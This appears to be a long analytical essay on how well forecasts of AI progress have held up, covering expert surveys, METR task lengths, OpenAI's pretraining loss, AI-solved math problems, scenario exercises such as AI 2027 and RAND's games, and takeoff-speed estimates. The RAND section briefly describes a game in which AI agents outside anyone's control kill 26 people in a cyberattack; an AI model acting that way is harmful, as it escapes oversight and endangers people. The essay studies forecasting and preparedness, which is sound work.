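LEAP's experts made the opposite mistake. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

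The miss is smaller than it looks. A reader of the Institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one model does so is higher if several try. But forecasters were predicting the best score that any model would achieve, so they should have allowed for a lucky result.

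The second near miss is the median expert's forecast that METR's task length at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened in under three weeks.

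Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling time of about seven months, which is METR's old estimate for the whole period since 2019. The four-month doubling time of recent years would have given 6.4 hours. The experts' answer therefore looks like an extrapolation of the slower trend, though they may have reached it another way.

The experts' longer-range forecast was far more cautious, with a median date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks. If the task length is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, reaching eight hours in 2030 means doubling only once every two and a half to three years, whereas the seven-month trend would get there in the autumn of 2027. These are medians of separate questions, so they may not describe any one expert, but they suggest that experts expected the trend on this measure to flatten over the longer span rather than leap suddenly.

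Forecasters who extend a trend can still choose the wrong curve. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. After that point, an ordinary logistic curve can at most double, but the 80% task length slightly more than doubled in the May update alone.

Some forecasts of when AI will beat superforecasters at forecasting may also prove too late. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives LEAP's median dates for AI to beat a 2024 superforecaster baseline: 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several models already matched superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes this in *Not So Fast*, partly because the test doesn't take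 its questions from people with real decisions to make. The LEAP dates are also for beating the baseline, not just matching it. Still, 2028 now looks the most plausible of the three.

### Two to three years ahead

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that results on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, were at the extreme high end of what forecasters had thought possible. Superforecasters were the furthest off. Machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated the results.

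The same pattern appeared in the 2022 XPT over a slightly longer span. Four of its 38 resolved questions were about what AI would score or win. The table gives the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice academic questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
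| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so they weren't independent and were closer to one large surprise than to four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' figures a 1 in 500 chance.

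The experts' advantage on AI didn't extend to the other subjects. Across the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. On climate technology, both groups expected too much change, and the experts expected more of it. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Expecting rapid change made forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen, so the experts' better results on AI may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

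Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Extrapolation's success here may be weak evidence of how well it predicts AI. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the two rules on all 38 questions together, and it explains that they did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI test scores, by contrast, rose by more than even the experts expected, so predicting no change must have failed badly on them.

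The trend rule's accuracy on AI alone would have depended on the question. No AI had ever won an Olympiad gold, so there was no series of results to extend, and continuing the record would have meant predicting no medal. Test scores had a history, but it was often short and steep. Suppose a score rose from 10% to 50% in a year. A straight line gives 90% after another year and an impossible 130% after two. An S-shaped curve through the same points gives 90% and then 99%. A line through several flat years before the rise would give much less than either. Someone who had extended the steep recent part would probably have beaten the superforecasters on MATH, but "extend the current trend" doesn't specify which part to extend.

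The evidence from shorter spans is more direct. The Cybench forecasters went wrong partly by ignoring the trend. When Epoch AI tested curves on AI results up to a year ahead, the best ones generally allowed for faster progress by reasoning models. Recent trends seem a better guide to measured abilities than a general sense of how hard the tasks are. First-time events, such as an Olympiad gold or a famous proof, have almost no trend to extend.

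XPT's organisers had also hoped to use the accuracy of people's short-term forecasts to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. This hasn't worked so far, because the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and views about long-term risks were all close to zero. More of the questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

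### Ten years and more

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why he learned little. Old forecasts are often too vague to score. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. The forecasts usually can't be compared with a simple rule, so nobody can tell whether they were hard to get right. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts and ran into several of the same problems.

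His examples also seem to show that some forecasts are too vague to check. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would rise from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 was good, since the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. In 1972, carbon dioxide in the air was forecast to reach 380 parts per million by 2000, and it reached about 370. But it is impossible to mark as right or wrong a 1964 forecast that automation would have produced "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000.

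Most forecasts that can be scored concern quantities that people were already measuring, which are the ones with trends to extend. Forecasts of something new tend to be vague because nobody has agreed how to measure it. A long-range track record built from old documents will therefore favour extrapolation even if breaks are common. Farmer and Lafond's test on technology costs, which reached 20 years ahead, has the same bias because it needed a long series of costs for every technology.

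Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, avoided much of this by writing precise questions in advance. In the project described in his 2005 book, experts forecast political and economic events between 1 and 25 years ahead. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due when the book was published, so its results on "long-term" accuracy mostly cover three to five years. Open Philanthropy notes that accuracy fell towards chance, but by less than people suggest when they cite the book, as they often do, as showing that experts do no better than chance at five years.

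Most of the 25-year forecasts fell due by 2022, but even perfect scores for them would be only loosely relevant to AI. A typical question was whether a country would deploy a nuclear or biological weapon, or whether its defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same. "Nothing much changes" is a strong answer to such questions. Tetlock's later and better-known tournament, which produced the idea of superforecasters, mostly covered periods of one to six months. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that slow feedback makes tournaments a poor fit for existential risks, and that short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes are hard to find.

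For AI itself, the longest informative test so far is a forecast that came true early. In ESPAI's 2023 round, researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem within 27 years, but it took three years. If the chance of a solution was the same each year until one was found, their forecast implied about a 7% chance of success that soon. The result is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it. Early successes are also seen before failures, since a forecast that is too optimistic about 2050 won't be known to have failed until then.

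### OpenAI's loss record

AI progress sped up on several measures in 2026, which makes it possible to compare how well each approach handles a possible break in the trend. The most striking case is pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. The model's average error is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that really came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would score 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would score 1.39.

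In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, using the same sample of its own code for each. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the newest model gave to the right piece of text used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

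The size of the change is uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. OpenAI admits that its sample is small. It also changed how it cuts text into pieces when it released GPT-4o in 2024. If the new pieces are longer, each one is harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress before 2026 and exaggerated the contrast. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the whole pattern, and a 2024 change can't easily produce a bend in 2026.

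A structural break has to last, and whether this change will is harder to say. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. The company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. A few months of data can't distinguish this from a lasting break, which would keep the loss falling at the new rate through 2027.

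Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that METR also saw a faster fall in 2026 on this curve, though it was less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. That fits gw's explanation fairly well.

### Different measures broke at different times

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on this stage. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among openly released reasoning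 models, capability at a given loss rises about half as fast as the best models' capability overall.

The two kinds of measure broke from trend at different times. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, began rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI finds that it has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared that September, compared with 6 points a year for other models. OpenAI's loss barely moved in that period, and Mowshowitz notes how little it differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. In early 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's index nor a similar one from METR shows a break at that point. METR tentatively suggests that models also differ in how well they use long outputs to work through a problem, and that doing this better can raise test scores without much change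 in loss.

An extrapolator can be right about one measure and badly wrong about another in the same year. A forecaster did not need to foresee the change in OpenAI's loss to extend Epoch's index through 2026, but anyone who extended the loss through 2024 would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

The doubling of Anthropic's pace, which METR attributed mostly to AI, is open to a similar reading. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, separates the public scores by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up once, Anthropic may simply have scaled up reinforcement learning later, and AI's help with the research would explain less of the speedup. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that it fits a one-time jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope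 1.63 times as steep as before, which is a smaller change than a doubling.

These explanations imply different forecasts. If AI's help caused the speed-up, more help should speed up progress further. If Anthropic sped up because it adopted a training method late, its new rate could stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics shows the clearest break. In December 2026 the LessWrong writer djbinder published "Quantifying the mathocalypse", which ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a year. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just disproving conjectures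 that a single counterexample can refute.

Luck can't plausibly explain a jump from fewer than one solution a year to 32 in half a year. But the new rate can't last long. At that rate, the other 68 problems would be solved in about 13 months, and they probably include many of the hardest. A forecaster who extended the new rate would soon have to predict another break, this time a slowdown.

Few people who forecast any of this gave a date. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, had written about a year earlier that AI might surpass people in mathematics by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and now thinks that forecast was, if anything, too slow. He and the forecasters who expected AI to speed up its own development anticipated the right kind of event. But AI Futures Project's model had implied that the speed-up at Anthropic was very unlikely to come so soon.

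Raschka recalls saying throughout 2025 that pretraining hadn't reached a plateau. He was right about the direction, but that statement wasn't a forecast of a sevenfold change. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters who expected a break have therefore been better at predicting what would happen than when. Poor timing is a weakness in a one-year forecast but matters much less in a fifteen-year one.

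### How soon the data could show a break

Forecasters who extend trends can account for a break only after they can see it in the data. How long that takes depends on how large the change is compared with the noise, and on who has the data.

In mathematics the delay could have been very short. At the old rate of less than one solution a year, the chance of four within any six months was about 1 in 700. At the new rate, four arrive in about three weeks. Anyone keeping count would have had strong evidence that the rate had changed within a month, plus the time needed to check the proofs.

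Epoch's index is much noisier. Individual scores are uncertain by roughly two to four points, and a line rising by 14 points a year takes three to six months to get that far above one rising by 6. It takes several more releases to tell a new slope from a single good model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, using data through November 2025, 19 months later. METR had suspected a faster trend in its own data by early 2025. The April 2024 date is only approximate, since it falls five months before the first reasoning models, which are supposed to have caused the change.

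The bend in OpenAI's loss came in February 2026, but the public didn't see it until November, mainly because the figures were secret. Staff with access to them could have noticed the bend after the first model or two. Outsiders had to rely on released models, and by May 2026 people were already debating whether the latest results marked the start of an acceleration, as in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

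A 19-month delay is longer than the horizon of a one-year forecast. Someone who waited for statistical proof of the 2024 break would have made every forecast for 2025 with the old slope. Respondents to AI Digest's survey forecast several tests more accurately than the old slope would have, probably because most had just seen o3 and didn't wait to confirm what it meant with a fitted line.

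## What scenario exercises do to near and distant forecasts

Forecasters who wait for the data to show a break may learn of it too late to plan for it. A scenario exercise lets people plan sooner, because its designers specify a sequence of events that includes the break, and usually an end date. A forecast is useful if its probability is about right, but a scenario can be useful as practice even if its events never happen.

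People can mistake a scenario for a forecast, partly because a detailed path sounds more likely than it is. Suppose a scenario reaches superhuman AI in ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. Each step is likely, but the whole path has only an 11% chance. Superhuman AI could be much more likely than that, since it could arrive by many other paths.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

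*AI 2027*, which AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI outperforms every human at every task by the end of 2027. The authors wrote the first period, then repeatedly wrote what would come next until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and started over. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which hundreds of people acted out how events might go.

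AI 2027 states where it stops extending trends. A note at the end of 2026 explains that the story up to then relies heavily on straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, AI speeds up AI research so much that the scenario forecasts faster progress than those trends imply. According to AI 2027, the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

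The switch comes about 20 months after publication. The authors say they are less certain after that point because later dates are harder to predict and because the effects of AI start to compound in 2027. The second reason depends on how capable AI has become, not on how far away the date is, so it would apply to 2027 even in a forecast made the month before.

This part of the story has held up fairly well so far. In the story, OpenBrain has a model by January 2027 that can double the pace of its algorithmic progress. That is close to METR's disputed estimate for Anthropic in November 2026, a result that the group's own forecasting model had suggested was very unlikely. The story was therefore more accurate than the forecasting model here, but one success doesn't show that stories are generally better, and the story's larger break is still to come.

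Daniel Kokotajlo presented *AI 2027* as a forecast in an interview with The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), where he said "we predict" fully autonomous, superhuman AI by the end of 2027 "or so". The group behind the scenario considered 2027 the most likely year, but its members' median dates were later. A story needs a single date, so it can't show that spread. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027* quotes one of the scenario's authors calling it a conservative position in which "the trends don't change". That description fits the scenario's 2025 and 2026, but not its 2027.

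The AI Futures Project introduces its next scenario, *AI 2040*, as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The group publishes its forecasts separately, in updates to the AI Futures Model such as the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), where the dates moved slightly earlier. Someone who saw only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could mistake the 13-year difference for a change in the group's forecast.

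AI Futures Project also runs a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, based on *AI 2027*. The game begins in April 2027, when, in the story, an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The designers chose this moment because it is the last one at which their forecast feels to them anything like a robust prediction. After that, governments might do almost anything. In more than 30 runs, players have invaded Taiwan or failed to notice the crisis, and a few games have ended in world war. Most runs end with superintelligence, but this is weak evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, because every game starts after AI has begun to speed up its own development.

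### RAND's games put the break next year

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of games called "Day After AGI". RAND's Rich Girven reports that it had run 52 games by late 2025, using nine different crises. In the format that *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials who must advise the president. They hear about a crisis, discuss what to do, and then learn that the situation has changed, usually for the worse.

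The game that Smith and colleagues describe starts with a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. RAND ran this game four times in 2025 with 50 players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

The designers set the games only 12 to 18 months ahead and tell players to assume that technology and world politics are otherwise much as they are today. Most forecasters would extend the trend over such a short horizon. RAND deliberately includes a large break because AI is improving quickly and officials may have to respond with the plans and equipment they already have. Keeping everything else the same makes the crisis easier to discuss but makes the break look more sudden. AI able to take over factories would probably have caused smaller incidents first,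 and governments would have reacted to them.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government support. Over six runs, players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

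RAND gave every group the same story, and the players formed their own views about the time available, so the exercise doesn't show that shorter lead times cause more aggressive advice. A player who already distrusted China might have both expected less time and seen more need for force. To test whether lead time itself affects the advice, RAND could tell some groups that the programme would take one year and others that it would take five.

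Girven describes the goal as preparedness, not prediction, and the games work well for that. Players in the cyberattack game wanted very different responses depending on whether China, terrorists or a rogue AI was to blame. But they also found some measures worth taking in every case, such as strengthening the defences of power and water systems. These would be useful whether the attack comes next year or in 2040. Sarma and colleagues likewise recommend using AGI forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for. They suggest that planners agree in advance on signs that would make them revise their assumptions, such as AI completing, on its own, software projects that take several weeks.

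### When the probabilities add up to more than 100%

Thinking hard about a scenario may change what people believe, even though a planner can use one without believing it. In experiments reported in his 2005 book, Tetlock asked experts about the possible futures of countries such as Canada and had them work through detailed scenarios leading to different outcomes. As they did so, they gave the outcomes higher probabilities, which added up to more than 100% even though only one outcome could happen. Experts who drew on many ideas had been the better forecasters in Tetlock's main study, but they were more prone to this mistake than those who relied on one big idea.

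This probably happens because people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how easily they can imagine it. An expert who is asked only whether Quebec will leave Canada might think of one or two ways it could happen. A detailed scenario adds another and makes it easy to picture, and the expert pays less attention to the alternatives while thinking about it. If the expert then works through the alternatives too, the estimate for each of them rises in turn, and nothing requires the expert to lower the earlier estimates.

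Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance by 2035. She then considers three separate ways it could arrive and gives them 15%, 12% and 8%, for a total of 35%. Next she gives a total of 90% to the things that could prevent it, such as a lack of money, strict laws or a flaw in current methods. Her estimates now add up to 125%, so she knows something is wrong. Scaling everything down to 100% would leave AGI at 28%. A forecaster who read only about the ways AGI could arrive would have stopped at 35% and seen no error, because that total is below 100%.

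Vivid accounts of a break carry this risk because they usually describe only one side. Slower progress is harder to turn into a story because less happens. AI Futures Project has offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios, but a reader who stops after *AI 2027* won't benefit from them. The risk may also grow with the forecast horizon, because known facts rule out many stories about next year but very few about 2040. This effect of the horizon is a guess, since Tetlock's experiments weren't about AI.

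The scenarios may also remind people of something they had wrongly ignored. In the example, 20% might have been too low because the forecaster had never considered that AI could automate AI research. If the total is above 100%, some figures must be too high, but the total doesn't show which. The safest approach is to describe every outcome in similar detail and then adjust the probabilities to total 100%.

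### Slow, moderate or rapid progress by 2030

Scenarios that describe the same date allow that check. In its first round in 2025, LEAP gave its panel three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow-progress scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI outperforms any freelance software engineer and shortens years of research to months or days. The moderate scenario falls between these two.

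The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey asked experts to predict a vote by the panel. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, quotes the question, which asked "what percent of LEAP panelists" would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress, but a scenario's probability can't be worked out from its predicted vote share alone. An election forecast, for example, may give a candidate 55% of the vote and a 90% chance of winning.

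titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that three questions had become mixed up. The institute's text described the chance of rapid progress, a footnote described the chance that the panel would choose "rapid", and the survey asked for the share of panelists who would choose it. The scoring rule rewarded people for giving the average share they expected across all possible futures. That average equals the chance of rapid progress if the panel will be unanimous and right, but otherwise it can be far off.

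For example, take an expert who answers 23% and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid. If he expects 5% to choose "rapid" even if progress is not rapid, his answer implies about a 21% chance of rapid progress. If he expects 20% to do so, it implies about a 4% chance. Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey. At least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question, and others may have done the same, so nobody knows whether the 23% reflects the chance of rapid progress or the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid".

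The institute corrected its text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design, arguing that a vote in 2030 will let it score the forecasts, while people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". Ezra Karger of the institute added that the error did not greatly affect the main findings, which is fair, since this was one of 18 questions. titotal suggests asking for both the chance of each scenario and a prediction of the panel's vote.

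LEAP's 2026 question about AGI fixes part of the problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for a real probability. But the institute still asked whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so each answer depends on what the forecaster believes about the panel as well as about AI.

Bouchard's first objection was to the choice of scenarios. Respondents had no fourth option for progress slower than "slow", and Bouchard considers even the slow scenario very ambitious. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. If the lowest option already assumes a lot of progress, people may think that much is certain.

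Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP study, replied that people who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario could still choose it as the best match, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached that level. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that a strong effect should have produced a mismatch with LEAP's other questions, where people could give very low answers, and he didn't think there was one. Bouchard answered, correctly, that you can't tell from one version of a question how much its wording matters. The institute could test this by adding a scenario with almost no progress for a random half of the panel. If the share for "rapid" fell much more than the share for "slow", the list of options would be shaping the forecast.

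### Economists who assumed rapid progress

Describing a break doesn't always make people expect dramatic consequences, since economists who had to assume one did not forecast an economic revolution. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave several groups a similar set of slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what the American economy would look like in 2030 and 2050. The groups included 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, and 38 very accurate forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2026). Respondents also gave the probability of each scenario, so this study avoided the confusion over votes. The average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61%.

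Without any assumption about AI, the median respondent in every group forecast annual growth of 2.5%, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. Assuming rapid AI progress, the economists forecast growth of 3.5%, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the drop, roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. Karger and colleagues call these effects substantial but not unprecedented. The American economy grew at about these rates after the Second World War, and participation was about this low before women took paid jobs in large numbers.

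In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, even though governments have slowed AI down, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. At the economists' 3.5% a year, that growth would take about 154 years.

One explanation is that the economists stayed too close to the trend. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, as cheaply and reliably as people do them now, and robots can help in any home or factory. Adding one percentage point to growth seems small for such a change. The economists cited historical base rates to explain their unconditional forecasts, and they may have started from the same rates when they assumed rapid progress, then adjusted too little.

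The other explanation is that the economists thought about what would hold the economy back. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it, and the instructions warned that laws, social norms and practical difficulties could delay its use. The economists also mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. But they gave these reasons for their unconditional forecasts too, so the same reasons may not explain the 3.5%. Slow adoption is also a less convincing explanation for 2050 than for 2035, because companies would have had 20 years to adopt what AI could already do in 2030.

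The spread of the answers gives some support to the second explanation. The economists' unconditional forecasts were fairly close together, but the range widened when they assumed rapid progress. If everyone had stayed near the historical growth rate, the answers should have remained close together. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' long-run disagreement was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not how soon it would arrive. The economic models they review also differ widely. One adds 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while in another productivity grows by more than 18% a year. A few economists could therefore expect a transformation even though the median forecast is 3.5%.

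Another difficulty is that the scenario stops in 2030 but the forecasts run 20 years further, so the economists had to decide for themselves what AI would do in between. An economist who imagined AI staying at its 2030 level would be forecasting a different world from one who imagined it continuing to improve, even though both were given the same scenario. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a small pilot survey that also used hypothetical scenarios, but asked how much AI progress itself would accelerate.

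A follow-up survey could separate habit from reasoning by removing the obstacles step by step. Researchers could ask the same economists to assume rapid progress by 2030, then add full adoption by 2040, and then add enough electricity and no new legal limits. If their growth forecasts rose sharply at one step, the obstacle removed there had been keeping them low. If the forecasts stayed near 3.5% throughout and the economists could not name another limit, they were most likely relying on the historical growth rate.

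## How the horizon affects estimates of takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after it reaches a stated threshold, such as human level. A forecast of it involves two periods, one from today until AI reaches the threshold and one from then until AI is far beyond it. Either period can be much longer than the other. Someone might expect human-level AI in fifty years and vastly superhuman AI a few months later, or human-level AI in two years followed by decades of slow improvement.

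Estimating the second wait by subtracting one median date from another can make takeoff look too slow. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gives an example in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview apparently from early in the year. His median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

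The difference arises because both waits could be very long. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to arrive in 2, 6 or 20 years, and the expert-level AI is equally likely to follow 1, 2 or 10 years later. The median wait for the coder is 6 years, and the median gap between the two is 2 years. But the median of the nine equally likely combinations puts the expert-level AI in year 12, six years after the median for the coder.

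### Two and thirty years after HLMI

Surveys can avoid this problem by measuring time from when the threshold is reached. ESPAI asked each participant one of three questions about what would follow HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording. One group assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years and within thirty years of that point. Another group estimated the chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions", meaning vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, over the same periods. Almost 300 people answered each question. The table shows their median answers and the annual hazards these imply.

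| Event after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Hazard, first 2 years | Hazard, next 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress | 20% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| AI vastly better than humans | 10% | 60% | 5% | 3% |

The thirty-year answers are much higher than the two-year answers, but they imply a lower probability per year. If the yearly probability from the first two years had continued, the thirty-year figures would have been 96% and 79%. If anything, the answers imply that the yearly probability is highest right after HLMI, so they don't suggest that researchers expect a break long afterward.

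The preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the longer interval for vastly better AI as 20 years in the text and 30 in a table. The questionnaire and the 2025 journal version both have 30. If the interval were 20 years, the later hazard would be 4.5% a year instead of 3%.

A third group judged the argument that, if AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance (41–60%) of being broadly correct. Of the respondents, 29% called it likely or quite likely and 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely.

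This looks more confident than the answers about explosive progress. If the hazard in the table drops from 11% to 5% at year two, the chance of explosive progress by year five is 31%. If the higher rate lasts all five years, the chance is 43%, which falls within the "even chance" range. Both figures are consistent with the survey, because anything from 20% to 80% would fit its two points. The argument is also only that progress "could" speed up this much, so a respondent can accept it and still doubt that progress will.

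### Medians can hide the shape

The hazards in the table come from medians, so they don't describe any one person's beliefs. An earlier survey shows how much this can matter. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They defined HLMI as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and asked how likely AI was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI.

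The medians were 10% within two years and 75% within thirty, which imply a nearly constant hazard of 5.3% a year for the first two years and 4.6% afterwards. The means were 19% and 62%, which imply a fall from 10.5% to 2.7%. The same answers therefore seem to show either a steady hazard or a drop of three-quarters, depending on which average is used. A few people who expected a very fast takeoff raised the two-year mean well above the median, and a few who doubted that it would ever happen lowered the thirty-year mean.

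ESPAI's falling hazards could have a similar cause. Respondents might all believe that takeoff will come quickly or not at all, or they might each expect a steady risk but disagree about its size. Publishing the hazards implied by each respondent's pair of answers would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Why the answers barely moved

In all three ESPAI rounds, the median probability of explosive progress was 20% at two years and 80% at thirty years. For vastly better AI, the two-year median stayed at 10%, while the thirty-year median rose from 50% in 2016 to 60% in 2022 and 2023. The median view of the feedback argument didn't change. Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, with 13 years of that shift occurring between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

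Researchers may simply have had a settled view of takeoff. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave them reasons to expect HLMI sooner, but little evidence about what AI would do after surpassing people at everything.

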